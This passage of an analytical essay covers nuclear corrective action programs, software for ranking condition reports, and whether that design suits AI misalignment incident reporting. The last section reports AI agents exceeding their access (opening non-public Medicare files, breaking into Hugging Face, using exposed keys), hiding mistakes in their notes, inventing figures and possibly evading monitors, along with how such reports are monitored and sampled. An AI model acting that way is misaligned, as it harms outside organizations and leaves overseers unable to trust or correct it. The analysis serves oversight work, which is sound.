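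This conflicts with another part of the industry's plan. INPO's advice, as the alliance applied it, was to evaluate fewer problems individually and more in aggregate. Plants can do this only if they can find all the related records. They could solve much of the problem by keeping a single point of entry, coding every report there, and sending the minor ones to the mechanics. This would also make it easier to route every report through the control room for the operability check. If reports were entered directly into the work management system, that system would need its own way to route them there.

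Moving a condition adverse to quality into another system wouldn't remove the plant's legal duties either. The NRC pointed out that all the relevant requirements of Appendix B would still apply, so a work management system that receives such conditions must meet them. This reduces the paperwork a plant can save by moving conditions there.

Finally, the NRC cautioned licensees against concentrating on Criterion XVI alone, because other parts of Appendix B apply to many of the same problems. The rules on workers' fitness for duty and the physical protection of plants also use corrective action programs, so a plant that redesigned its program might break a rule its engineers seldom think about.

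The agency wrote that it "does not endorse, accept, or reject NEI 16-07". Its comments applied to the May draft, which NEI could still change. NEI avoided a long negotiation by not asking for endorsement, but an inspector could cite a plant even if it had followed the report exactly.

Others treated NEI 16-07 as authoritative even though it had not been endorsed. Uesaka and Murakami, writing in Japan, present it as the document that defines conditions adverse to quality in the United States. They say the definition depends partly on whether performance was deficient. Criterion XVI includes failures and malfunctions whether or not anyone performed badly, so a plant that used the narrower definition might not count a pump that simply wore out as a condition adverse to quality.

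The NRC's 2026 inspection changes make it more important where a plant records its problems. Procedure 71152 still covers work management and any other process that handles deficiencies in risk-significant equipment, and resident inspectors can follow a problem into those processes. But the NRC has told its inspectors that the Commission narrowed the periodic team inspection to "licensee corrective action programs". A team that reads this literally might not look at problems the plant has moved out of its corrective action program.

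### What the industry reported

Prairie Island cut its corrective action backlog by 90 percent, according to the Utilities Service Alliance. Hope Creek halved its root cause evaluations and did 20 percent fewer apparent cause evaluations. These are undated industry claims, and the alliance credited the reductions to INPO's initiative rather than to NEI's bulletins.

A manager at Prairie Island said the smaller backlog let the plant concentrate on more significant issues and resolve them on time. The smaller backlog alone doesn't prove this, because a backlog can also shrink when staff cancel work, move it to another system or give it a lower rank. Under the procedure Xcel used at Prairie Island in 2014, level D work didn't count toward the backlog. A plant with 1,000 open actions could therefore have reported a 90 percent reduction by ranking 900 of them D, without repairing anything. The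 age of the remaining serious actions would be better evidence of whether the plant was resolving significant issues on time.

Hope Creek's figure is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. If the plant normally did four root cause evaluations a year, it would do two or fewer in about 24 percent of years by chance. If it normally did 20, it would do ten or fewer in only about 1 percent of years, so a drop that large would almost certainly reflect a change in the number of serious events or in the plant's policy. Fewer evaluations could be an improvement if investigators used the extra time to do the remaining ones well.

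In BIC Magazine's *First year successes of Nuclear Promise initiative add up*, Duke Energy's coordinator for the campaign described a "huge reduction" in the administrative burden of corrective action programs. The public savings figures cover the whole campaign. In February 2017, NEI reported nearly $650 million in potential savings from 46 bulletins, according to World Nuclear News' *US nuclear efficiency initiative identifies savings*. By the end of that year, there were 67 bulletins and the figure had reached $1.6 billion.

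In NEI's *Forward Strategy* (2018), the institute's chief executive wrote that the industry had "realized" the $1.6 billion in savings, but elsewhere the document calls them "enabled", which could mean only that the bulletins made them possible. NEI also reported that generating costs had fallen 19 percent since their 2012 peak. Much of that fall came before the campaign. By E&E News' rounded figures, costs had already dropped 12.5 percent when executives set their goal, from about $40 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to about $35.

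### Better focus or lost information?

NEI said plants had stayed as safe and reliable as before, but its evidence doesn't show whether the changes to corrective action had any effect. It cited a low rate of industrial accidents, which measures harm to workers rather than the condition of emergency equipment. It also cited an average capacity factor of 91.9 percent, which is the share of electricity reactors produced out of what they could have produced running at full power all year. That figure was for 2015, before NEI issued any of these bulletins.

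The NRC's figures on precursors and sudden shutdowns, which are more independent, show no sharp deterioration since the cuts. This is some reassurance that the cuts did no great harm across the industry, though a few plants could still have had trouble.

The campaign also changed how plants maintained equipment. Nuclear Engineering International's *The birth of value-based maintenance* describes another bulletin, which encouraged managers to give up "zero tolerance" of equipment failures and accept some that had little consequence. If minor failures rose after 2017, either this policy or the changes to corrective action could explain the increase. A fall in reports might only mean that workers no longer thought such failures were worth reporting.

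A plant could tell the difference better by looking at several measures together:

| Measure | If the plant focused better | If it lost information |
|---|---|---|
| Problems recorded in all systems combined | About the same | Fewer, with no matching improvement in equipment |
| Delay in correcting serious problems | Shorter | About the same or longer |
| Repeat failures of safety equipment | Steady or fewer | More |
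| Share of faults first revealed by breakdowns or outside inspectors | Steady or lower | Higher |
| Diverted reports that belonged in the program | Few | Many |

Plants could also test new rules on old reports before adopting them. In 2017, the industry planned to do this for a related project by applying proposed criteria for starting operability determinations to a sample of past condition reports from two fleets (NEI, 2017). For NEI 16-07, testers could use reports whose outcomes they already knew and see which serious ones would have left the program or received only a short investigation.

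A random sample would contain too few serious reports, so the testers should collect known cases from many plants and mix them with ordinary reports so that the people applying the rules can't recognize them. If the rules kept all of 60 serious reports in the program, they would probably miss no more than about 5 percent of serious reports in actual use, because rules that missed 5 percent would pass this test only about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰). But the test can't show whether workers will keep filing reports under the new rules, or whether a busy committee will apply them as carefully as the testers did.

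Another way would be to compare plants that made the changes early with plants that made them late. Suppose 27 of 54 sites changed a year before the others, and each site normally has four repeat failures of safety equipment a year. The late sites would have about 108 such failures that year. If the changes raised the rate by half, the early sites would have about 162, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A 20 percent rise would bring their total to only about 130, which researchers could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

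## Can software rank the reports?

A plant can also save screening time by having software rank its condition reports, while keeping them all in the corrective action program. US plants began using such systems between 2017 and 2019, according to EPRI. By 2022, one utility was letting software rank about a fifth of its reports without a committee, but in most projects people still checked nearly every result.

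### From old reports to a confidence score

The usual tool is a text classifier, a program that sorts documents using patterns from documents that people have already sorted. Building and using one takes roughly six steps:

1. The plant gathers tens of thousands of old condition reports, with the level that screeners gave each one. These levels are the "labels".
2. Developers remove any information that arrived after the screening. If the file on an old valve leak includes the repair record, the program may come to rely on details that a new report can't contain.
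3. The program turns the text into numbers. The simplest method counts words. Newer ones use context, so "pump" and "bearing", which appear in similar sentences, get similar numbers.
4. During training, the program adjusts its settings until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Developers then test it on reports they had held back.
5. For each new report, the program suggests a level and gives a confidence score.
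6. If the score is above the plant's threshold, the report skips the committee. Otherwise, people rank it.

A report of a packing leak on an office heating valve may resemble hundreds of old reports that screeners ranked low, so it gets a high confidence score and skips the meeting. Unexplained rust on an air filter has few precedents and should go to people. But classifiers can also give high confidence scores to wrong answers when a report is unlike any in their training data. EPRI therefore recommends a separate check for unfamiliar reports, along with rules that always send certain subjects, such as safety culture, to people.

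EPRI sets the most economical confidence threshold at C/(V + C), where V is the value of correctly automating one report and C is the average cost of a mistake. With its example figures of $100 and $2,400, the threshold is 96 percent. But a few very expensive mistakes can make up most of that average cost. If one mistake in 1,000 led to a $10 million loss, C would rise by $10,000 and the threshold to 99.2 percent. EPRI also warns that confidence scores are almost always miscalibrated, so the software may be right less often than its scores suggest. It advises plants to start with very high thresholds.

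### The Exelon project and MIRACLE

Exelon, then the largest US nuclear operator, developed a classifier with Idaho National Laboratory and the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes. *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project* (Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges, 2021) described it at an NRC workshop in August 2021. One aim was to find functional failures under the Maintenance Rule. Jensen Hughes says that without software, an engineer has to check every report for these failures.

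The classifier used the worker's description and the answers to yes-or-no screening questions. It calculated how strongly phrases of one to three words pointed to a significant problem, then combined the results in a neural network. In the team's flowchart, reports scoring above 80 percent went to a committee, those between 50 and 80 percent went to a system engineer, and those below 50 percent got no further review. If the scores are true probabilities, which they may not be, a report with a 45 percent chance of being significant would get no further review.

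The team tested two versions on reports it had held back from training:

| Version | Real problems missed | False alarms among flagged reports |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 6% | 3% |
| Network combined with other measures | 2% | 20% |

For every 100 real problems, the combined version would find four more than the network alone and raise about 22 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if the test set had the same mix of reports as a real plant, but if the team added extra serious reports to the test set, false alarms would be more common in actual use.

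The results table gives percentages without counts, so the 2 percent could be one missed report out of 50. It also doesn't name the class tested. The presentation's term "system issues" suggests functional failures, so the 2 percent is probably not the share of conditions adverse to quality that the software missed. Exelon doesn't appear to have published that share.

In a November update under the same title, Alvey, Miller and Al Rashdan (2021) stated goals of cutting screening effort by about 80 percent and eventually 95 percent. Exelon planned a pilot for early 2022, but its results don't appear to be public.

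Idaho National Laboratory developed MIRACLE, a set of programs for analyzing condition reports. *MIRACLE*, by Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues, describes a model that scores how likely a report is to involve a condition adverse to quality. The programs can also group reports by topic without using screeners' labels. Given an invented report of an evacuation siren that failed to sound, they identified "emergency planning" and "communication equipment" as the main topics.

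The laboratory also tested whether a model trained at one utility would work at another. A model trained on one utility's reports scored 84 percent on that utility's data and 77 percent on a second utility's. The second utility's model scored 90 percent on its own data and 75 percent on the first utility's. Differences in equipment, vocabulary and ranking habits could explain the drops. A model trained on both utilities' reports did slightly better than either utility's own model.

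### Savings and accuracy claims

MIRACLE's developers make larger claims with less evidence. Krome and colleagues write that it performs 5 percent better than competing products, but they don't describe a test. In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, Al Rashdan says "the machine outperformed the human every time", but gives no figures. To show that a program outperforms people, testers would need correct answers from somewhere other than ordinary screening, because a program scored against the screeners' own labels can at best match them.

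Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* that AI could save $0.88 million of the $1.53 million that screening costs per reactor each year. They based this figure on estimates of how long people spend on each step and how much of it AI could take over. They did not observe these savings at a plant.

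Utilities gave EPRI some results from actual use, although EPRI didn't check them independently:

| Utility | Use of the software | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| D | Recommended a legal class and severity level for each report | Class right 96.9% of the time, severity 83.1%, both 80.0% |
| E | Pilot for ranking priority | About 79% accurate, too low to automate |
| G | Ranked about 20% of reports without the committee | No errors in the significance level |

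Utility D, whose plant has about 9,000 reports a year, said the software had cut the cost of screening from $112 a report to about $13. At that rate, screening would cost $117,000 a year, which wouldn't cover the software's annual fee of $125,000, let alone the time of the staff who still reviewed its recommendations.

Utility G's perfect record is also hard to assess. The utility handles about 20,000 reports a year, so the software ranked about 4,000 on its own. If people rechecked a random 5 percent of those, or 200, they would find no mistakes about one time in 20 (0.985²⁰⁰) even if the software ranked 1.5 percent of the 4,000, or 60 a year, incorrectly. EPRI found no specific quality control methods at any of the utilities and wrote that none was monitoring its system as core software.

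### Mistakes in the training data

A classifier learns to repeat screeners' decisions, including the wrong ones. If Davis-Besse had trained one on its reports from the 1990s, the software would probably have classified boric acid on the reactor's lid as a minor problem caused by leaking flanges.

There can be as many wrong labels as serious reports. EPRI estimates anecdotally that screeners make mistakes in 1 to 2 percent of the most important fields. Exelon has had about 409,000 reports since 2017, according to its November presentation, and about 4,200 of them were in the top three of five severity levels. If 1 percent of the severity labels were wrong, there would be about 4,100 mistakes. Many would probably be harmless disagreements over borderline cases, but developers can't assume they all are.

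The problem can get worse if developers later retrain the software on its own decisions, because this raises its confidence in them without any new evidence. EPRI recommends leaving those decisions out of the training data and permanently sending 5 to 10 percent of eligible reports through the normal process. The screeners shouldn't know which reports are in the sample.

Developers could reduce the software's dependence on old labels by training it on outcomes, such as whether the equipment failed again or an investigation raised the report's level. But plants investigate few low-ranked reports, so outcome data is least complete for those reports, where it would be most useful for training.

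### Too few serious reports

Even Exelon's large database contained only five reports at the highest severity level and 239 at the next. If developers kept a tenth of these for testing, they would have about 24. A classifier that caught all 24 could still miss 12 percent of such reports in normal use, because a classifier with that miss rate would catch all 24 about one time in 20 (0.88²⁴).

Combining data from several companies would help if they use the same definitions. *A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework for U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (2024) takes another approach to finding rare events. A first stage discards reports that clearly don't describe the events of interest, and a language model classifies the rest. Those events then make up a larger share of the reports the language model classifies, but it can't recover a serious report that the first stage discarded.

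Exelon's team warned that overall accuracy is a poor measure for software too. Utility D's 96.9 percent accuracy implies about 280 wrong recommendations a year, but doesn't show how many of them would have treated an adverse condition as harmless.

*Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models* (2024) tested a language model that had written instructions for separating safety events from other reports. After the researchers revised the instructions to reduce false alarms, the model was 78.9 percent accurate. It found 89.3 percent of the safety events, a more useful measure than accuracy, and missed about one in nine. The instructions defined safety events mostly as injuries, illnesses and hazards to people, so the test doesn't show whether the model could recognize a threat to the reactor. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, and a current one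 might do much better.

### The case for using software anyway

Human screeners also miss serious reports, so it makes little sense to demand perfection from software. A classifier applies the same learned standard to every report, regardless of how long the meeting has lasted or who is absent. Language models are less consistent, because small changes in their instructions can change their answers, as Al Rashdan and colleagues acknowledge.

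Software that ranks reports consistently also repeats its mistakes. For example, if it misreads one kind of valve report, it may misrank every report of that kind until someone notices. But developers can then correct the software and rerun it on every old report, while no committee has time to screen them all again.

Software can also search all of a plant's reports for connections that trend codes miss. At Davis-Besse, a search for boric acid and rust could have brought together reports about the reactor lid, the air coolers and the clogged filters.

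The safest way to use a classifier is probably as an addition to human review of every report. Suppose that each week it picks the 20 low-ranked reports it rates most likely to be serious, and an engineer spends five minutes on each. This would take less than two hours a week. The classifier would miss some of the same problems as the committee that supplied its labels, but it could catch lapses of attention and departures from the committee's usual standard. Using it this way would save no labor, however, and utilities buy the software mainly to save labor.

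### What plants and the NRC are doing now

Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, as reporting that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and most had accepted. It also describes NIVA, a virtual assistant that Atomic Canyon launched in August. *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (Patel, 2026) places such tools in the context of the operating experience, research and guidance that plants have accumulated over decades. Helping staff use this material is different from letting software decide which reports skip a committee, and there seems to be no public count of plants that let software make that decision.

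Screening software is on sale. Nuclearn (2026) lists "CAP AI" among its main products. It also says that a newer product, which combines condition reports with sensor data to diagnose equipment, is in use at several plants and has brought "significant improvements", but it gives no figures. The Nuclear Energy Institute says Xcel has developed its own models to screen reports and help correct the problems.

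The NRC has mostly welcomed the technology. EPRI wrote in 2022 that the agency was planning a regulatory framework for AI, and that early signs suggested it would focus on plant operations rather than administrative work such as screening. The NRC's *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, published that year, noted that resident inspectors would have to understand the AI that some licensees were using to monitor maintenance. Idaho National Laboratory, which licenses MIRACLE, prepared the study for the agency.

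NRC staff have also tested AI. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated sensor readings from reactor pumps. The models recognized the six faults they were built to detect but did worse on a leak in a heat exchanger, partly because the chosen readings didn't capture it well. Text classifiers work differently, but they can also fail on a new kind of problem, especially when the report leaves out the important detail.

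The agency's more recent announcements concern its own use of AI. In March 2026, most of its AI projects were still pilots, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). That September, officials promised a new strategy that would judge AI by results such as less paperwork for inspectors, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The NRC doesn't appear to have issued rules specifically for software that ranks condition reports, and the licensee remains responsible for any condition the software misses.

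Exelon's team also wanted to help the NRC prepare inspections by sharing plant data and automatically listing trends and significant conditions. This could help the smaller inspection teams that the agency introduced in 2026. But if inspectors rely on a list produced by the same classifier that ranks the reports, they may overlook those it wrongly ranked as minor. They could avoid this by running their own searches and inspecting a random sample of the reports that skipped the committee. To investigate a mistake, they would also need to know which model version and threshold the plant used at the time, and EPRI advises plants to record both.

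## Would the design work for reports of anomalous AI behavior?

AI companies have also begun to collect problem reports. Many describe what the industry calls misalignment, in which a model does something nobody intended, such as hiding a mistake or entering a computer system without permission. As at a nuclear plant, the first description may not show how serious the problem is. Much of a corrective action program would work for AI developers, but they would need far more automation, clearer limits on what a model may do, and stronger outside checks.

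### How developers learn of problems

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as potential sources of reports of possible safety incidents. Under the framework, staff decide whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is and whom to notify. Investigators then look for its root cause and scope.

Automated monitoring covers the most activity. In five months, OpenAI checked tens of millions of sessions in which its staff used coding agents, models that can take actions such as running programs. According to IT Brief UK, no real session reached the top severity level and about 1,000 set off moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the system. That is about seven alerts a day, far fewer than the 43 reports per meeting at the plant in EPRI's survey.

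OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This is good evidence only if employees reported many interactions. Employees and the monitor may also overlook the same subtle cases.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets a low threshold for employees to speak up. It says that anyone unsure whether something counts as misconduct should "tell us anyway". AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that the policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a concern within two business days and to check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

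Outsiders also find problems. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode.

### Existing ways to sort incidents

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, along with six incident reports. Any employee can now flag a case and ask for its disclosure, but technical staff decide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the framework's three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within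 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

These tracks sort cases by how much work remains before publication, not by how serious they are. Cases that affect another organization go on the slowest track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, although OpenAI intends to publish a first notice about them as soon as possible. A public report could expose a weakness that the other organization hasn't fixed, which is a reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the organization.

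The OECD's monitor uses AI to label news stories as "incidents" if harm has occurred and "hazards" if harm was plausible but has not happened. Its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes an incident because users lost data, while *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) describes a hazard. These labels are useful for counting cases but don't rank them. A lost spreadsheet would be an incident, while an agent nearly disabling a hospital's computers and a company's general warning about future models would both be hazards.

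The law mainly covers the most serious cases. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice allows two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

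These duties resemble a plant's duty to send the NRC licensee event reports more than its duty to correct every condition adverse to quality. The California definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent that opens some non-public files would probably fall outside it. The deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't apply to incidents nobody has noticed.

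### Months to recognize a breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10.

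OpenAI therefore took up to 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email to recognize what had happened, and about 29 more to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

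In a second case, the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI didn't connect the warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and other agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation under way didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 5, after agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders handling it didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant.

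OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its evaluations. Starting on July 11, the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected, and did not realize until July 20 that its own agents were responsible. As at Davis-Besse, people had dealt with each sign separately.

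Some of the six cases published in September had also gone unrecognized or undisclosed for months. The dates below for the three smaller cases come from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*:

| Case | Happened | Recognized | Disclosed by OpenAI |
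|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opened non-public Medicare files | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10, to the agency |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Model added unrelated instructions to its own working notes | July 18 | August 9 | September 16 |
| Model used an exposed access key and invented figures | May 15 | May 25 | September 16 |
| Model uploaded a file so that it could cite it | Apparently October 2025 | May 25 | September 16 |

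According to The Indian Express, the developers Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened. These are the cases companies eventually found, so they can't show how long the average case takes to find or how many remain undiscovered.

### Filing and ranking

An AI developer could start with one database for every anomaly, whether a person or software noticed it. Monitoring software would file most entries. A person would need to write only a sentence or two about what the model did, while the system recorded the model's version, its task and the tools it could use. As at Xcel, the filer should keep any explanation separate from the observation. If the team that saw the message board in May had filed such a report, the people responding in July could have found it with a search.

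Screeners would then rank each report by the harm the behavior could cause, not just the harm it did. Australian officials marked the Medicare breach "low" in impact, and the deputy prime minister called its effects "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Those descriptions were fair to the damage done, but the agent had kept going after the site refused it access. An agent that does this on a system holding patient records could do much more harm.

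The obvious objection is that a screener with enough imagination can turn any oddity into a catastrophe. A narrower question would help: what could the same behavior do with the access that the developer already gives this model elsewhere, or plans to give it? Applied to four of the 2026 cases, it might produce these rankings:

| Behavior | Harm done | Harm possible with other access | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
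| Invents figures and names a false source | One wrong answer | A bad medical or financial decision | Middle |
| Puts a shared workbook on a public website | Apparently none | Exposure of confidential records | High |
| Continues after a website refuses access | Non-public statistics opened | Theft of personal data | High |
| Leaves itself notes to hide mistakes | A misleading answer | Reviewers can't trust its other work | High |

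OpenAI already seems to reason this way in some cases. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring gives top priority to incidents like the workbook upload, though the agents were only trying to share a file with one another.

A report's rank should also rise when the problem recurs, but a simple count won't work because a model that handles a million tasks will repeat almost any mistake. It would be better to raise the rank when the problem returns after a supposed fix, appears in a new model or a new kind of task, or occurs at a clearly higher rate. OpenAI's repairs in July cleared the message board, and agents had built another by July 8. The first rule would have sent the report of the second board straight to the top level, but only if somebody had recorded the original board as a problem to fix.

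### Deciding whether the model keeps running

The decision to keep using a model should be separate from the ranking, as it is for equipment at a plant. Services Australia rated the Medicare portal incident as low impact but still took the portal offline the same day, because limited damage didn't mean the portal was safe to leave running.

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether to stop an evaluation, which would continue by default. Under the company's new policy, staff will get an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and work will pause automatically if they don't resolve it, according to CyberScoop. This is stricter than the NRC's approach, which presumes equipment is operable until someone finds a substantive effect.

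The stricter default makes sense for an experiment, because pausing it for a few hours wastes some of the developer's computing time and usually harms no one else. It makes less sense for a product that hospitals or businesses depend on. The developer could instead remove the risky ability and leave the rest running, for example by letting the model read files but not send them anywhere. Someone outside the team that wants the results should make the decision and write down the reasons, because that team has the most to lose from a pause.

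### Trends and closed reports

Trending should work better for AI than for valves in one respect, because a developer can count how many tasks a model performed, while a plant rarely knows how many chances a worker had to make a mistake. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behavior in 2.15 percent of the working summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. At the lower rate, 100,000 summaries would contain about 270 cases, give or take about 16 by chance. If the rate rose by half, the count would reach about 405, and an analyst would see the change at once, whereas a trend in valve leaks can take months to appear.

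The codes should cover what the model did, which version did it, what access it had, and who or what noticed the behavior. A code for the cause would often be a guess. Software can also look for patterns that nobody has coded. OpenAI has used models to search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, check whether the model had misbehaved, and group the cases by theme. This could find problems that bothered users but went unreported, though it would miss problems that left users satisfied, such as a convincing invented figure.

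None of this would catch a serious report that a screener or program has closed as minor. To find such reports, people who had no part in the first decision should re-read some of the closed ones. Suppose a developer closes a million reports in a year, and the re-readers choose 3,000 at random and find nothing serious. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate of serious reports would be about 1 in 1,000, so the million could still include about 1,000 of them. If there were exactly 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would miss them all about 5 percent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰).

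To lower that bound to ten serious reports, the re-readers would have to examine about 260,000 reports and find no serious ones (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). At five minutes each, that would take about 11 people a year. The calculation also assumes that they recognize every serious report they read. If they recognize only half, the bound from the sample of 3,000 rises to about 2,000 serious reports.

A targeted sample is better than a random one for finding problems. Suppose the million closed reports include 200 serious ones. A random sample of 3,000 would probably contain one or none. If serious reports are 20 times as common among reports of, say, unexplained contact with outside systems, a sample of 3,000 of those would contain about 12. But finding no problems in the targeted sample would be little evidence about the other reports, so the developer needs both kinds of sample.

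OpenAI re-read old records in the retrospective review that found the Medicare breach. By late 2026 it was using about 7,000 specialized chips to examine 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organizations. The review showed that old records can contain serious problems that nobody recognized at the time. But OpenAI uses its own models to help with the reading, and a model trained on earlier decisions can repeat their mistakes, as screening software at a plant can. A different company's model, with people checking a sample of its results, would be more independent.

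### Where the comparison fails

A plant has about 10,000 reports a year, and people can read them all. Suppose an AI developer monitors two billion agent runs, and its software wrongly flags one in 1,000. That would produce two million false alarms, and reading them at ten minutes each would take about 167 people a full year. Developers can therefore use people only for the last stage of screening, and software will make most decisions to treat something as minor. OpenAI's coding monitor raises few alerts, which could mean that problems are rare or that its threshold is high.

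The plants' practice of reporting everything is also less useful when there are many reports. Unlike workers, programs will keep filing reports without encouragement, so a developer can raise the threshold for automated reports as long as it keeps the threshold low for people and stores the raw records in case it needs to search them again.

AI systems have no agreed definition of safe function. Davis-Besse's engineers could compare the flow of water through the reactor with two numbers. OpenAI defines misalignment as behavior inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, so a screener has to work out what somebody intended. Whether an act is right can also depend on the setting. For example, OpenAI lets some agents communicate when they share a task, but the agents on the message board were supposed to be working alone.

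Developers could narrow the problem by writing limits for each use before it begins. "Don't use credentials that the user didn't supply" and "don't write to outside websites" are clear enough for most reviewers to agree on. Such limits would have covered several of the 2026 cases, but they would do little about vaguer problems, such as a model that flatters users into bad decisions. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory".

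An AI developer may replace a model within months, before finishing its investigation, whereas a plant may run the same pump for decades and continue to use what it learned about the bearings. The new model may have the same problem if the cause lies in training that both models share. Axios reported that OpenAI found it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for getting answers by unintended methods. An investigation should therefore cover every model trained in a similar way, just as a plant that finds one bad bearing has to check the others.

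Developers have one advantage over plants in testing a remedy, because they can often rerun the same task 3,000 times, while a plant can't recreate a pump failure that many times. If the problem never returns, its true rate on that task is probably below 1 in 1,000. The result may not hold in other settings. CyberScoop reported that in OpenAI's tests, the tendency of unreleased models to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions. A test in that setup would have misled developers about how the same models behaved in a research experiment.

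Unlike a leaking valve, an AI system may behave differently when it is observed. Some AI agents reason about how their developer will grade them. During the Hugging Face attack, agents kept going partly because they wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's governance framework anticipates models that subtly underperform when tested and, at its highest tier of risk, models that evade human control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect.

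Unlike a valve, an agent can leave its own mistakes out of the record, as the crew at Watts Bar did with the control room log. The fall in suspicious summaries from 2.15 to 0.27 percent could mean that the newer model hides less, or that it hides things in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Developers can get better evidence from records that the agent can't edit, such as logs of network traffic. They can also plant known faults in a model's work and see how many the monitor catches, although a capable model might notice the test.

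### Who checks the developer?

The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants, but no regulator appears to do the same at AI developers. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, independently investigated the agents' behavior in the Hugging Face attack, but only after the damage was done. In the wiki case, outsiders had to piece the events together from public traces, which an agent that misbehaves inside a company's own network may not leave.

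Outside reviewers would need access to the whole database, including closed reports, and the right to choose their own sample. They would also need enough technical help to question the developer's explanations. The NRC's inspectors at Davis-Besse failed to question the plant's explanations.

Some opponents of AI regulation argue that restrictive rules would slow innovation and weaken the United States in its competition with China (Gulf News), but this argument is stronger against long approval procedures than against record-keeping. Developers can adopt most of the scheme without a law, and OpenAI is already doing the most expensive part, reviewing old records, after the fact. But under a voluntary scheme, the company that looks hardest will find the most problems and may get the worst headlines. OpenAI warned that its six reports don't show how often misalignment occurs (The Korea Times,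 *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). If every large developer had to report on the same terms and include the number of tasks its models had performed, readers could at least compare rates.

Mandatory notices would also need someone to read them. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went to a public inbox that attracted hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. They took almost 36 hours to notice it, and the prime minister's office didn't hear for another eight days. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. If such a rule brought in thousands of notices a year, the government would need a screening committee too.
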